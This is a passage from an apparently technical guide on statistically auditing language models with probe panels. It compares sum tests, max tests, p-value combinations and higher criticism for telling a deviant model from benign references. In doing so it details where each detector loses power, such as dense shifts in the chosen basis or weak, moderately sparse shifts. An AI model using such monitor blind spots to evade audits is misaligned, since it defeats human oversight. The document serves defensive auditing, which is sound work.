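For a probe panel, the equivalent is to remove each benign model from the reference in turn, treat it as the suspect, and repeat every step, including any fitting of probes and choice of layer. If a test at the 5% level flags two of 20 benign models, chance could explain that, but eight of 20 would mean that the standard errors are too small. Like the noise experiments of Hai and Li, this catches mistakes in the procedure that a formula would miss. It can't show how the test handles benign differences that are missing from the reference. Khilar's detector had no false positives in its original checks because every clean model in them had the same learning rate, and the error was discovered only after someone trained clean models differently.

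## Sparse and dense deviations: sum tests, max tests and their combination

The auditor uses the reference mean and standard error for each probe to compute a deviation vector z₁, …, z_p, and must then reduce it to one verdict. The simplest options are to add up the squared deviations (a sum test) or to look only at the largest one (a max test). Each can catch deviations that the other usually misses.

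The calculations below treat the probes as independent and each z_j as normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The lecture notes *Multiple Testing 2* (2020) call this setting the Gaussian sequence model. Real probes are correlated, which changes the cut-offs, sometimes by a lot.

### Counting the shifted probes

Write δ_j for the true mean of z_j, which is the shift of probe j in standard errors. A benign suspect has δ_j = 0 for every probe. For a deviant suspect, the two most useful numbers are m, the count of probes with a non-zero shift, and the total squared shift

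$$\lambda = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j^2$$

A deviation is sparse if m is small compared with √p, and dense if m is large compared with it. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses similar definitions. In its sparse case, m is far below √p / log p (with natural logarithms), and in its dense case, m is √p multiplied by a factor that grows with the sample size. For 1,000 probes, √p is about 32, but 32 deviating probes is not a sharp cutoff, because these definitions describe what happens as the number of probes grows without limit.

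Hardly any shift in a real model would be exactly zero, so counting non-zero shifts isn't a practical way to measure sparsity. The effective number of shifted probes, λ² / Σδ_j⁴, can be used instead. It equals m when m probes shift by the same amount and the rest don't shift. If one probe shifts by 5 and the other 999 shift by 0.1, it is about 2, which fits the intuition that this deviation is sparse.

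### The same deviation in two bases

Whether a deviation is sparse depends on which probes the auditor chose. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with independent noise of equal size, and a feature direction that weights them all equally. The suspect model's activations shift by 5 standard errors, only along this direction. If the panel consists of 1,000 mutually perpendicular feature directions including this one, only that probe shifts, by 5 standard errors, so the deviation is as sparse as possible. If the panel consists of the neurons themselves, the same deviation shifts every probe by 5/√1,000 ≈ 0.16 standard errors, so it is as dense as possible.

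Going from neurons to perpendicular features is a rotation, which preserves lengths, so λ is 25 in both panels and a sum test gives the same result in both. At the 5% level, the max test detects this deviation about 84% of the time in the feature panel but about 6% of the time in the neuron panel, barely more than its false positive rate.

A deviation that is dense across neurons can also be sparse in another basis. If every one of the 1,000 neurons shifts by 0.3, the shift along the direction that weights them all equally is 0.3 × √1,000 ≈ 9.5, and a single probe along that direction would almost always detect it. Every deviation is sparse in a basis with an axis pointing along it, but the auditor has to choose the basis before seeing the suspect.

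Chen, Liang and Feng (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables*, note that for any invertible matrix A, a mean vector μ is zero exactly when Aμ is zero. Transforming the data by A therefore leaves the null hypothesis unchanged, but the largest standardised entry of the transformed data depends on A. They simulated eight correlation structures and compared a max test on the original variables with two max tests on transformed variables. In two of the eight, the tests on transformed variables had power close to 1 at every sparsity tried, while the power of the test on the original variables tended to fall as the deviation spread over more variables.

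For language models, the basis matters most when choosing between neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Training pushes an SAE to use few features at a time, so a fault that matches one learned feature would be sparse in the SAE panel and could well be dense in neurons, which would favour a max test on SAE features. A fault with no matching feature might spread over many features. There are also more SAE features than activation dimensions, so going from neurons to features is not a rotation, and even the sum test could give different results on the two panels.

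### The sum test

The test statistic is

$$T_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} z_j^2$$

If the suspect is benign, the total follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p. For 1,000 probes, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 44.7, and the auditor rejects at the 5% level when the total exceeds 1,074.7.

A shift of δ_j raises the mean of z_j² by δ_j² and its variance by 4δ_j². The total then has mean p + λ and variance 2p + 4λ, and for a large panel its distribution is close to normal. The power at level α is therefore about

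$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda - z_\alpha\sqrt{2p}}{\sqrt{2p + 4\lambda}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is its one-sided cut-off, 1.645 for α = 5%. The power depends on the deviation only through λ. It makes no difference how many probes carry the shift or which way each one moves.

The formula also gives the usual rule of thumb that λ must be well above √p for good power. With 1,000 probes and λ = √p ≈ 32, power is about 17%. It reaches 50% at a λ of about 75 and 90% at about 140, or 4.4√p. A λ of 140 could come from a shift of 0.37 in every probe, which is too small to detect in any single probe, or from a shift of 11.8 in one probe, which is obvious from that probe alone.

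### The max test

The max test uses only

$$T_{\max} = \max_{1 \le j \le p} |z_j|$$

and rejects when it exceeds a cut-off t. The chance that at least one benign probe crosses t is at most the sum of the separate chances, p × 2(1 − Φ(t)). Setting this bound equal to α gives the Bonferroni threshold, which for 1,000 probes at the 5% level is 4.06. For independent probes the exact cut-off is 4.05, so the bound costs almost nothing. It also holds under any correlation between the probes, and *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) counts this as an advantage over higher criticism, whose null distribution changes a great deal even under weak dependence.

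The threshold grows very slowly with the size of the panel. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the expected number of benign entries beyond t is p·exp(−t²/2), which falls to 1 at t = √(2 log p). That is 3.72 for 1,000 probes, and the 5% threshold is slightly higher. A probe whose true shift equals the threshold crosses it half the time, so the max test needs at least one shift near √(2 log p) or above. In *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem*, Ma, Feng and Wang (2024) prove a version of this rule, in which power tends to 1 as the sample and the panel grow if some variable shifts by more than √((2 + ε) log p) standard errors, for any fixed ε above zero. Several shifted probes lower the requirement somewhat, because any of them could cross the threshold.

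A more precise approximation uses the fact that, for a benign suspect, T_max² − 2 log p + log log p approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maxima. Feng and colleagues set their cut-off this way. For 1,000 independent probes the cut-off is 4.08, which gives a real false positive rate of 4.3% instead of 5%. Ma and colleagues warn that this convergence can be slow enough to distort error rates seriously when the standard errors are estimated. They instead use a wild bootstrap, which subtracts the sample mean from every observation, then repeatedly multiplies each centred observation by +1 or −1 at random and recomputes the statistic. This would suit an auditor testing a batch of inputs, but for a whole model it would reproduce only the variation between prompts, σ²/n, and miss the variation between benign models, τ².

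Irrelevant probes affect the power of the two tests very differently. Suppose one probe in a panel of 1,000 shifts by 5 standard deviations, and the auditor adds unshifted probes until the panel has 16,000, about the size of an SAE layer. The Bonferroni threshold rises only from 4.06 to 4.66, and the power of the max test falls from 84% to 65%. The power of the sum test falls from 14% to 7%.

### Power on 1,000 probes

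If every probe shifts by 0.3, λ = 1,000 × 0.09 = 90. The total averages 1,090 with a standard deviation of 48.6, and exceeds its cut-off about 62% of the time. Each probe has only a 0.009% chance of crossing 4.06, so the max test has a power of about 9%.

Now suppose one probe shifts by 5 and the other 999 don't. Then λ is 25, the total averages 1,025, and the sum test has about 14% power. The shifted probe crosses the 4.06 threshold about 83% of the time, and chance crossings among the others raise the max test's power to 84%.

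These examples differ in λ as well as in sparsity, so the table below fixes λ at 90 and spreads it over more and more probes. The last column shows a combined test that rejects if either the sum test or the max test gives a p-value below about 2.5%. All figures are approximate.

| Shifted probes | Shift in each | Sum test | Max test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.49 | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
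| 10 | 3.00 | 62% | 80% | 81% |
| 14 | 2.54 | 62% | 62% | 71% |
| 30 | 1.73 | 62% | 30% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 62% | 13% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 62% | 9% | 52% |

The sum and max tests perform equally well at about 14 shifted probes. This is less than half of √1,000, so √p is only a rough guide at this panel size. The max test also deteriorates quickly. When 30 probes (3% of the panel) each shift by a substantial 1.73, it misses the deviation 70% of the time.

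Giessing and Fan (2023) call the preference for sum tests on dense deviations and max tests on sparse ones "statistical folklore", and prove a form of it in *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*. They study tests based on the norm (Σ|z_j|^q)^(1/q), where a larger q gives more weight to the largest entries. The test with q = 2 is equivalent to a sum test, and the test with infinite q is a max test. By their measure of efficiency, q = 2 is the most powerful choice against dense deviations. Against sparse ones, the best q is the logarithm of the number of entries (about 7 for 1,000 entries), and the resulting test behaves much like a max test.

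Some deviations are hard for both tests to detect. If 20 probes each shift by 1.12, λ is again 25, and the sum test has 14% power and the max test 8%. The 2010 paper *Global testing under sparse alternatives* proves that, for a range of signal strengths, the max test becomes powerless as the panel grows while higher criticism detects the deviation with near certainty.

### Why the sum and the maximum are nearly independent

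An auditor who doesn't know whether to expect a sparse or a dense deviation can run both a sum test and a max test. Combining their p-values requires knowing how they depend on each other. In a large panel the dependence is weak, even though both tests use the same z's. Among 1,000 benign probes, the largest squared deviation is typically about 11.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The sum of the squared deviations has a standard deviation of 44.7, nearly all of it due to the other 999 probes, so knowing the maximum barely helps predict the sum.

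Feng and colleagues prove that if the z's are jointly normal and not too strongly correlated, the standardised sum of squares and the centred maximum become independent as p grows. Earlier theorems covered independent variables, or sequences in which the correlation between two entries depends only on how far apart they are in the list. The second assumption makes little sense for probes, which have no natural order. Feng and colleagues give the example of stocks sorted alphabetically, where Apple and Microsoft can be far apart and still strongly correlated.

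Their conditions require that no pairwise correlation approach 1 in absolute value. For each variable, the sum of its squared correlations with all the others can be at most a power of log p. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures variance along the direction in which the panel varies most, must grow more slowly than √p / log p, and there are matching limits on the smallest eigenvalue. A panel where every pair of probes has the same correlation ρ > 0 violates the eigenvalue condition however small ρ is, because its largest eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)ρ, which grows in proportion to p. A factor that affects every probe, such as text length, could produce roughly this pattern.

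The other restriction is normality, which Feng and colleagues say their proof depends on. Chen, Liang and Feng do not assume normality and allow fairly heavy tails, but they compute the maximum after a transformation that removes the correlations, and they require the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to stay within fixed bounds. The sum and the maximum are not asymptotically independent when the variables have infinite variance, because a few extreme values then dominate both. SAE features have finite variance in practice, but a feature that is nearly always zero and occasionally very large could have a similar effect in a panel of limited size. In *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) handle heavy tails by using only the direction of each observation from the centre. They prove that the resulting sum and max statistics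 are also asymptotically independent.

### Combining the two p-values

Let p_S be the p-value of the sum test and p_M that of the max test. The minimum-p method takes the smaller of the two and corrects for having had two chances:

$$p_{\text{min}} = 1 - \bigl(1 - \min(p_S, p_M)\bigr)^2$$

At the 5% level, the combined test rejects when either p-value is below 1 − √0.95 ≈ 0.0253. This cut-off assumes that the two p-values are independent. A cut-off of 0.025 is valid under any dependence and loses almost no power, so this method hardly needs the independence theorem.

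Fisher's method relies on a fact that the course notes *Global testing* use to derive it. If a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as it should be for a benign suspect, then −2 log p follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. For two independent p-values,

$$F = -2\log p_S - 2\log p_M$$

has four degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value works out as k(1 − log k), where k = p_S·p_M. Independence matters much more here. If the two p-values were always identical, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level would flag 9.3% of benign suspects.

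Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, transform each p-value in a different way. For two equally weighted tests, their statistic is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\tan\bigl[(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_S)\pi\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\tan\bigl[(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_M)\pi\bigr]$$

and the combined p-value is ½ − arctan(C)/π. The tangent turns a uniform p-value into a variable with a standard Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. The average of two independent standard Cauchy variables is itself standard Cauchy, and so is the average of two identical ones. Liu and Xie prove that the formula remains a good approximation for small p-values under arbitrary dependence.

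Ma and colleagues point out a gap in that guarantee. They understand the existing proofs to require that the underlying test statistics be jointly normal. The sum test is approximately normal in a large panel, but the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, and they know of no theorem that covers a mixture of the two under arbitrary dependence. The sum and the maximum are independent, which closes this gap.

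Suppose the max test gives 0.004 and the sum test gives 0.30. For the Cauchy method, the two tangents are 79.57 and 0.73, their average is 40.15, and the combined p-value is 0.0079. Minimum-p gives 1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.0080. With Fisher's method, k is 0.0012 and the result is 0.0093. The methods differ much more for other pairs of p-values:

| p-values of the two tests | Minimum-p | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
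| 0.004 and 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.997 |

Fisher's method combines the evidence from both p-values, so two results that each just miss the 5% level become significant together. Minimum-p uses only the smaller p-value. With the Cauchy method, a p-value very close to 1 produces a huge negative tangent, which can cancel a clearly significant result from the other test. This could happen if the reference standard errors were too large for most probes, because the sum of squared deviations would then be unusually small and its p-value close to 1. Minimum-p is therefore safer when the calibration is in doubt.

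Long, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* that the Cauchy method has at least as much power as the minimum-p method when the number of p-values goes to infinity. This result is relevant to an auditor who applies the Cauchy formula directly to the p-values of 1,000 probes, but is of little help when combining only two. For two p-values, Chen, Liang and Feng found in simulations that Fisher's method usually had more power than minimum-p.

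An auditor with enough benign models can avoid the assumptions about dependence by computing the combined value for each model and ranking the suspect's value among the benign ones. The same approach works for any single-number summary of the deviation vector.

### The price of running both tests

The minimum-p method rejects whenever the sum test or the max test would reject at level α/2, so its power is never lower than that of the better test at α/2. For 1,000 probes at the 5% level, halving α noticeably reduces power, although Feng and colleagues argue that the difference between α and α/2 is negligible when α is small. When every probe shifts by 0.3, the combined test has a power of about 52%, ten percentage points less than the sum test alone. When one probe shifts by 5, its power is about 80%, against 84% for the max test alone. Stricter levels reduce this loss of power only slowly.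 Halving α moves the sum test's cut-off by about 0.32 standard deviations at α = 5% and by 0.20 at α = 0.1%.

This loss is small compared with the loss from picking the wrong test, which would leave the auditor with only 9% or 14% power. The combination can also outperform both tests. When the sum and max tests each have 62% power, the combination reaches about 71% because it has two nearly separate chances to detect the same deviation.

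Feng and colleagues checked the false positive rate of the minimum-p combination in simulations with 100 or 200 observations of 200, 400 or 600 variables, using three correlation structures and three distributions, two of them with heavier tails than the normal. Across these 54 settings, the rate at a nominal 5% level ranged from 3.3% to 7.5%. The sum test alone ranged from 4.4% to 6.8% and the max test from 2.5% to 8.2%, so most of the inaccuracy seems to come from the max test. These rates would be tolerable for a first screening at the 5% level, but they don't show how the method behaves at 0.1%, where errors in the tails matter more.

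To compare power, Chen, Liang and Feng simulated 120 observations of 200 variables. They held the squared length of the mean vector at 0.5 and spread it over 1 to 20 variables. The sum test's power stayed close to 25% throughout, while the max tests lost power in most settings as the shift spread over more variables. In most scenarios, the Fisher combination matched the max tests when few variables had shifted and outperformed them when many had.

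Feng and colleagues also tried the tests on monthly returns of 374 stocks in the S&P 500 between January 2005 and November 2018. The null hypothesis was that every stock's average return equalled the risk-free rate. They drew a random sample of n months, ran the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times for each n. With 30 months, the max, sum and combined tests rejected in 35%, 39% and 40% of samples. With 100 months, the figures were 52%, 86% and 83%, so the combined test rejected almost as often as the sum test. The deviation is plausibly dense, because most of the average returns were positive.

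Because the true average returns are unknown, these percentages aren't strictly power. The dataset covers only 167 months, so samples of 100 months overlap heavily. Stock returns also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the weak-correlation condition doubtful.

The effect in their other dataset, which relates an online phone retailer's daily revenue to its advertising spending on 164 search keywords, seems to be sparse. The max test gave a p-value of 0.0056, the sum test 0.14 and the combination 0.011. After Feng and colleagues moved the two keywords most correlated with revenue into the baseline model, none of the tests detected an effect among the remaining keywords. An auditor relying on the sum test would have missed an effect that apparently came from two of the 164 keywords.

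### Adding up the k largest deviations

Ma and colleagues study T_k, the sum of the k largest squared deviations. It equals the squared maximum when k = 1 and the full sum when k = p, the number of variables. When fewer than ten variables had shifted, they found that power was highest with k equal to the number of shifted variables. With between 10 and 20 shifted variables, the exact choice of k mattered much less, provided that k was at least that number.

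Since the auditor doesn't know how many probes deviate, Ma and colleagues use several values of k and combine the p-values with the Cauchy method. They use k = 5 and then p/2, p/4, p/8 and so on, stopping before k drops below 20. For a panel of p = 1,000 probes, this gives k = 5, 32, 63, 125, 250 and 500. They prove that T_k with a fixed k is asymptotically independent of T_k with a k that grows with the number of probes, which extends the result for the sum and the maximum.

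In their simulations with 100 and 200 variables, this test had better overall power than a combination of just the sum and the maximum, after they adjusted every test to the same actual false positive rate. The advantage makes sense for deviations of intermediate sparsity, such as the 30 shifted probes in the table above, because adding up only the 32 largest squares leaves out most of the noise from the other probes. Calibration is more complicated, though, because the smaller sums don't follow a standard distribution. Ma and colleagues obtain every p-value by bootstrap, and an auditor comparing whole models would need enough benign models to replace the bootstrap.

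## Higher criticism and the limits of detection

The sum and max tests often fail when, for example, 16 of 1,000 probes each shift by one or two standard errors. Higher criticism suits such cases. It counts the probes with small p-values and compares the count with the number expected by chance. Its main advantage is that, as the panel grows, it provably detects every sparse deviation that any test could detect, apart from borderline cases.

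### The rare-and-weak model

The theorem applies to a simplified suspect. Most of its probes don't shift, a small random fraction shift by the same amount μ, and the deviations are independent with a standard deviation of 1. About p^(1−β) of the p probes shift, so a higher β means fewer shifted probes. A second number, r, sets the size of the shift:

$$\mu = \sqrt{2 r \log p}$$

The value β = 1/2, at which √p probes shift, separates sparse deviations from dense ones. At r = 1, the shift is about as large as the largest deviation in a benign panel (3.72 for 1,000 probes). When r is below 1, a typical shifted probe deviates no more than the most extreme benign ones.

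Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, give the example of detecting a biological weapon early. A few districts report a symptom slightly more often than usual, but nobody knows which districts to watch, and no district's figures are alarming on their own.

The detection boundary ρ*(β) is the value of r that separates detectable deviations from undetectable ones. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, credits Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin with deriving it independently:

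$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ (1 - \sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

If r is above ρ*(β), there is a test whose false positive and false negative rates both approach zero as p grows. If r is below it, the two rates of any test add up to nearly 1 once p is large. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the probes and flagging 5% of suspects at random, which gives a 5% false positive rate and a 95% false negative rate. The boundary is the same whether the shifts are all upward or a mix of upward and downward.

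For the max test, the boundary is (1 − √(1−β))² for all β between 1/2 and 1. The largest of m standard normal values is about √(2 log m), so the highest of the p^(1−β) shifted probes reaches about μ + √(2(1−β) log p). The max test succeeds if this exceeds √(2 log p), the level that benign probes reach. Dividing both sides by √(2 log p) gives √r > 1 − √(1−β). In the limit, then, no test can improve on the max test above β = 3/4, but a better test is possible between 1/2 and 3/4.

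Donoho and Jin prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which picks out significant results while limiting the share of false ones, has the same boundary as the max test. Fisher's method, applied to all p p-values, fails for every β above 1/2 because a few shifted probes barely change a sum over the whole panel.

For 1,000 probes, the formulas give these limits, in standard errors:

| β | Shifted probes | Smallest shift for any test | Smallest shift for the max test |
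|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 22 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.60 | 16 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

These limits apply to infinitely large panels, and detection with a real panel of 1,000 probes requires much larger shifts. If two probes shift by 2.5, the max test at the 5% level detects them only about 17% of the time. They would have to shift by about 4.5 for the test to have 90% power.

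### Looking beyond the size of the shift

Donoho and Jin found that, when testing for too many large deviations, a cut-off above the size of the shift works better than one equal to it. In one of their simulations, 1,000 out of a million values shift upwards by 2.04. About 500 shifted values and 21,000 benign ones exceed 2.04. The benign count has a standard deviation of about 143, so the excess is 3.4 standard deviations. At twice the shift, 4.07, about 21 shifted values and 23 benign ones remain. The excess is now 4.3 standard deviations, because raising the cut-off removes a larger share of the benign values than of the shifted ones.

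The same calculation gives the detection boundary. Write the cut-off as √(2q log p). Ignoring slowly changing factors, about p^(1−q) benign deviations exceed it, with a standard deviation of p^((1−q)/2). The number of shifted deviations above it is about p^(1−β−(√q−√r)²), as long as q is greater than r. The excess, in standard deviations, is therefore p raised to the power

$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - (\sqrt{q} - \sqrt{r})^2$$

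If r is below 1/4, this exponent is largest at q = 4r, a cut-off of twice the shift, where it equals r − (β − 1/2). If r is 1/4 or more, twice the shift is at or beyond the largest benign deviations expected, so the best cut-off is q = 1, with an exponent of (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². The excess grows with the size of the panel when the exponent is positive. Setting each expression to zero and solving for r gives the two halves of ρ*(β).

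When shifts are weak, the evidence is the number of fairly small p-values, and the smallest may all come from benign probes. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* points out that a test can detect such a deviation with near certainty even when any list of suspicious variables would consist almost entirely of false positives. An auditor would then know that the suspect deviates from the reference, but not which probes are affected.

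### When more than √p probes shift

Below β = 1/2, the smallest detectable shift gets smaller as the panel grows, because enough probes shift to affect a sum over the whole panel. The directions of the shifts now matter. If they are random, the sum test is essentially optimal, as *Global testing under sparse alternatives* proves for independent variables. With m shifted probes, the sum test succeeds when mμ²/√p grows without limit, and every test fails when that ratio falls to zero.

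If all the shifts go the same way, summing the deviations works better than summing their squares, because benign deviations tend to cancel. Detection then depends on the ratio mμ/√p, in line with the lower bound for this case in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013). If 178 of 1,000 probes shift (β = 0.25), the ratio for random directions reaches 1 at a shift of 0.42, and the ratio for a common direction does so at 0.18. A plain sum would be worth trying on a panel where a higher score on any probe means worse behaviour.

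According to Kou and Walther (2019, *Large-Scale inference with block structure*), higher criticism is also optimal in the dense case when all the shifts are positive. For shifts in both directions, *Global testing under sparse alternatives* recommends running both higher criticism and the sum test, with a Bonferroni correction for the two tests.

### Computing the statistic

The idea comes from John Tukey's class notes of 1976. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a second-level test that compares the share of significant results with the share expected by chance, in standard deviations:

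$$\frac{\sqrt{p}\,(\text{share significant at } \alpha - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The psychologist's score is −0.43. Tukey fixed α at 5%, but the best cut-off depends on β and r, which the auditor doesn't know. Donoho and Jin therefore try every cut-off up to some limit, usually 1/2, and take the highest score. The score can only peak at one of the observed p-values, so it's enough to sort them from smallest, p₍₁₎, to largest and compute

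$$HC^* = \max_{1 \le i \le p/2} \frac{\sqrt{p}\,\bigl(i/p - p_{(i)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\bigl(1 - p_{(i)}\bigr)}}$$

Suppose a panel has 100 probes, and the smallest p-value is 0.003. Bonferroni at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0005, so the max test doesn't flag the suspect. But eight of the p-values are no larger than 0.02, where chance would produce two on average. The term for the eighth p-value is

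$$\frac{\sqrt{100}\,(0.08 - 0.02)}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}} = \frac{0.6}{0.14} \approx 4.3$$

With made-up values for some of the other p-values, the calculation looks like this:

| Rank i | p-value | Share observed, i/100 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 1.7 |

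If the remaining terms are lower, HC* is 4.3. Sorting is the slowest step, so computing HC* takes little time even for a panel with hundreds of thousands of features.

### Why the maximum needs its own threshold

Under a normal distribution, a score of 4.3 has a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 110,000. That p-value greatly overstates the evidence, for two reasons. First, the distribution of the count is skewed when the expected count is only two, and the real chance of eight or more p-values below 0.02 is about 1 in 1,100. Second, the auditor kept the highest score from up to 50 cut-offs, which will be fairly high even for a benign suspect.

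The auditor can fix this by simulating the threshold: draw p random numbers between 0 and 1 as benign p-values, compute the statistic, repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile. Donoho and Jin (2015) ran this simulation 100,000 times for each of several panel sizes in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. For 1,000 p-values, the 5% threshold for HC* was 4.77, while a formula based on the large-p limit gives 3.00. The threshold barely changes between 1,000 and 125,000 p-values, so it's probably similar for 100, in which case the example's score of 4.3 would not be significant.

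Most of the gap between 3.00 and 4.77 comes from the smallest p-value. If the suspect is benign, the first term of HC* is distributed approximately as 1/√E − √E, where E is an exponential variable with mean 1. Its chance of exceeding a large value t is about 1/t², which falls very slowly as t rises. Under this approximation, the first term alone exceeds 4.77 for about 4% of benign suspects, which accounts for most of the 5% false positive rate. At the 1% level, the simulated threshold rises to 10.08. A single p-value below about 0.0000097 is enough to cross it, and the Bonferroni cut-off is nearly the same, at 0.00001. At strict levels, HC* is therefore little more than a max test, and any other kind of evidence must be very strong to cross the threshold.

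To fix this, Donoho and Jin skip every term whose p-value is 1/p or smaller. This version, HC⁺, has the same detection boundary. For 1,000 p-values, its threshold is 3.17 at the 5% level and 3.95 at the 1% level. If the thresholds for 100 p-values are similar, the example is significant with HC⁺ at both levels.

HC⁺ changes little when only one probe is extreme, because even a probe that shifts by ten standard errors adds only one to the count at each cut-off. An auditor who uses HC⁺ should probably also run a max test, splitting the false positive rate equally between the two.

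### Berk–Jones and its relatives

The Berk–Jones statistic compares the same two shares, i/p and p₍ᵢ₎, but uses a likelihood ratio for the count where higher criticism uses a difference in standard deviations:

$$BJ = \max_{i \le p/2} \left[\, i \log\frac{i/p}{p_{(i)}} + (p - i)\log\frac{1 - i/p}{1 - p_{(i)}} \right]$$

It includes only terms where p₍ᵢ₎ is below i/p. If eight of 100 p-values are at or below 0.02, the term is 8 log 4 + 92 log(0.92/0.98) = 11.09 − 5.81 = 5.28.

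Berk–Jones is much less sensitive than higher criticism to one tiny p-value. About one in 1,000 benign panels of 100 probes has a p-value of 0.00001 or lower. At that value, the first higher criticism term is 31.6, seven times the term for the eight p-values in the example. The first Berk–Jones term is 5.9, about the same as the 5.28 for the eight p-values.

Higher criticism and Berk–Jones both belong to a family of statistics that Jager and Wellner built from φ-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions. Here they measure how far the observed share of small p-values is from the expected share. Members of the family are indexed by a number s, where s = 1 gives Berk–Jones and s = 2 gives half the square of higher criticism. Kou and Walther note that every member with s between −1 and 2 reaches the detection boundary, so the boundary can't be used to choose among them.

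Donoho and Jin show that for some deviations higher criticism grows faster than Berk–Jones as the number of probes increases, but Kou and Walther write that Berk–Jones appears to perform better in finite samples. Finite-sample performance matters more for an auditor with 1,000 probes, and comparing the two statistics on simulated plausible deviations takes little compute.

### How large the panel has to be

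A common objection to the theory is that it takes effect extremely slowly as the number of probes grows, which Donoho and Jin acknowledge in their 2004 paper. They consider deviations with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which are above the boundary and so detectable with near certainty in a large enough panel. With a million probes, the average excess at the best cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations, while the typical higher criticism score of a benign panel is 2.29 by the large-p formula. With ten billion probes, the figures are 2.29 and 2.50, so the deviation would still be hard to tell from chance.

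Suppose 16 of 1,000 probes shift by 1.2 in random directions, which puts them on the detection boundary. The variance of the likelihood ratio limits the average power of any test at the 5% level to at most about 17%, even if the auditor knows how many probes shift and by how much. The sum test already achieves about 13%, so higher criticism can't improve on it by much here, regardless of how the two tests compare as the number of probes goes to infinity.

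Higher criticism can also do considerably worse than the sum test. When 30 of 1,000 probes shift by 1.73, the sum test has 62% power. Higher criticism would probably miss this deviation more often than not, because the number of probes past the best single cut-off averages only about 1.8 standard deviations above the benign count, while the HC⁺ threshold is 3.17.

Higher criticism works better with larger panels and larger shifts. In Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, it clearly separated benign panels of a million values from panels in which 1,000 of the values had shifted by 2. The theory helps explain why one test should beat another at a given sparsity, but an auditor needs simulations at the actual panel size to estimate how much power to expect.

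### Unequal and clustered shifts

The basic model also assumes that every shifted probe shifts by the same amount, which is unlikely in a language model. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, drop this assumption and the assumption of normality. They derive the boundary for a wide class of distributions and prove that higher criticism reaches it without needing the distribution of the shifts as an input. If each shift is √(2r log p) times a random factor, the boundary depends on the largest value the factor can take, not on its average. A very large panel will include some shifted probes with factors near that maximum, but a panel with only 16 shifted probes may include none, so this result is optimistic for small panels.

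Unequal shifts also help the max test. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* analyses shifts drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Detection is then possible when τ exceeds √(β/(1−β)), which is 1.2 for β = 0.6 and 3 for β = 0.9. Like higher criticism, the max test reaches this limit for every β above 1/2, because a few shifts are large enough for it to detect. The theoretical advantage of higher criticism over the max test therefore depends on the shifts being of similar size, which an auditor has little reason to expect.

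Adjacent shifts are easier to detect than scattered ones. Kou and Walther study signals that come in blocks, such as a disease outbreak that affects neighbouring squares on a map. If 16 adjacent values out of 1,000 shift, averaging over candidate intervals lowers the smallest detectable shift from about 1.2 to 0.7 standard errors, again in the large-p limit. Their structured versions of higher criticism and Berk–Jones search intervals of many lengths and remain optimal when there are no blocks. Readings of one probe at every token of a long text have a meaningful order, unlike a list of unrelated concept probes. However, the method requires independent values, and readings at neighbouring tokens are rarely independent.

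### When the benign distribution is unknown

The p-values in higher criticism are accurate only if the benign distribution used to compute them is accurate, and Arias-Castro and Wang stress that most earlier work assumes this distribution is known exactly. If an auditor underestimates every standard error by about 9%, a benign suspect's standardized deviations will have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. About 69 of 1,000 probes will then be more than two estimated standard errors from the mean, instead of the expected 45.5. The score at this cut-off averages about 3.6, above the 5% threshold for HC⁺, so the test would flag most benign suspects.

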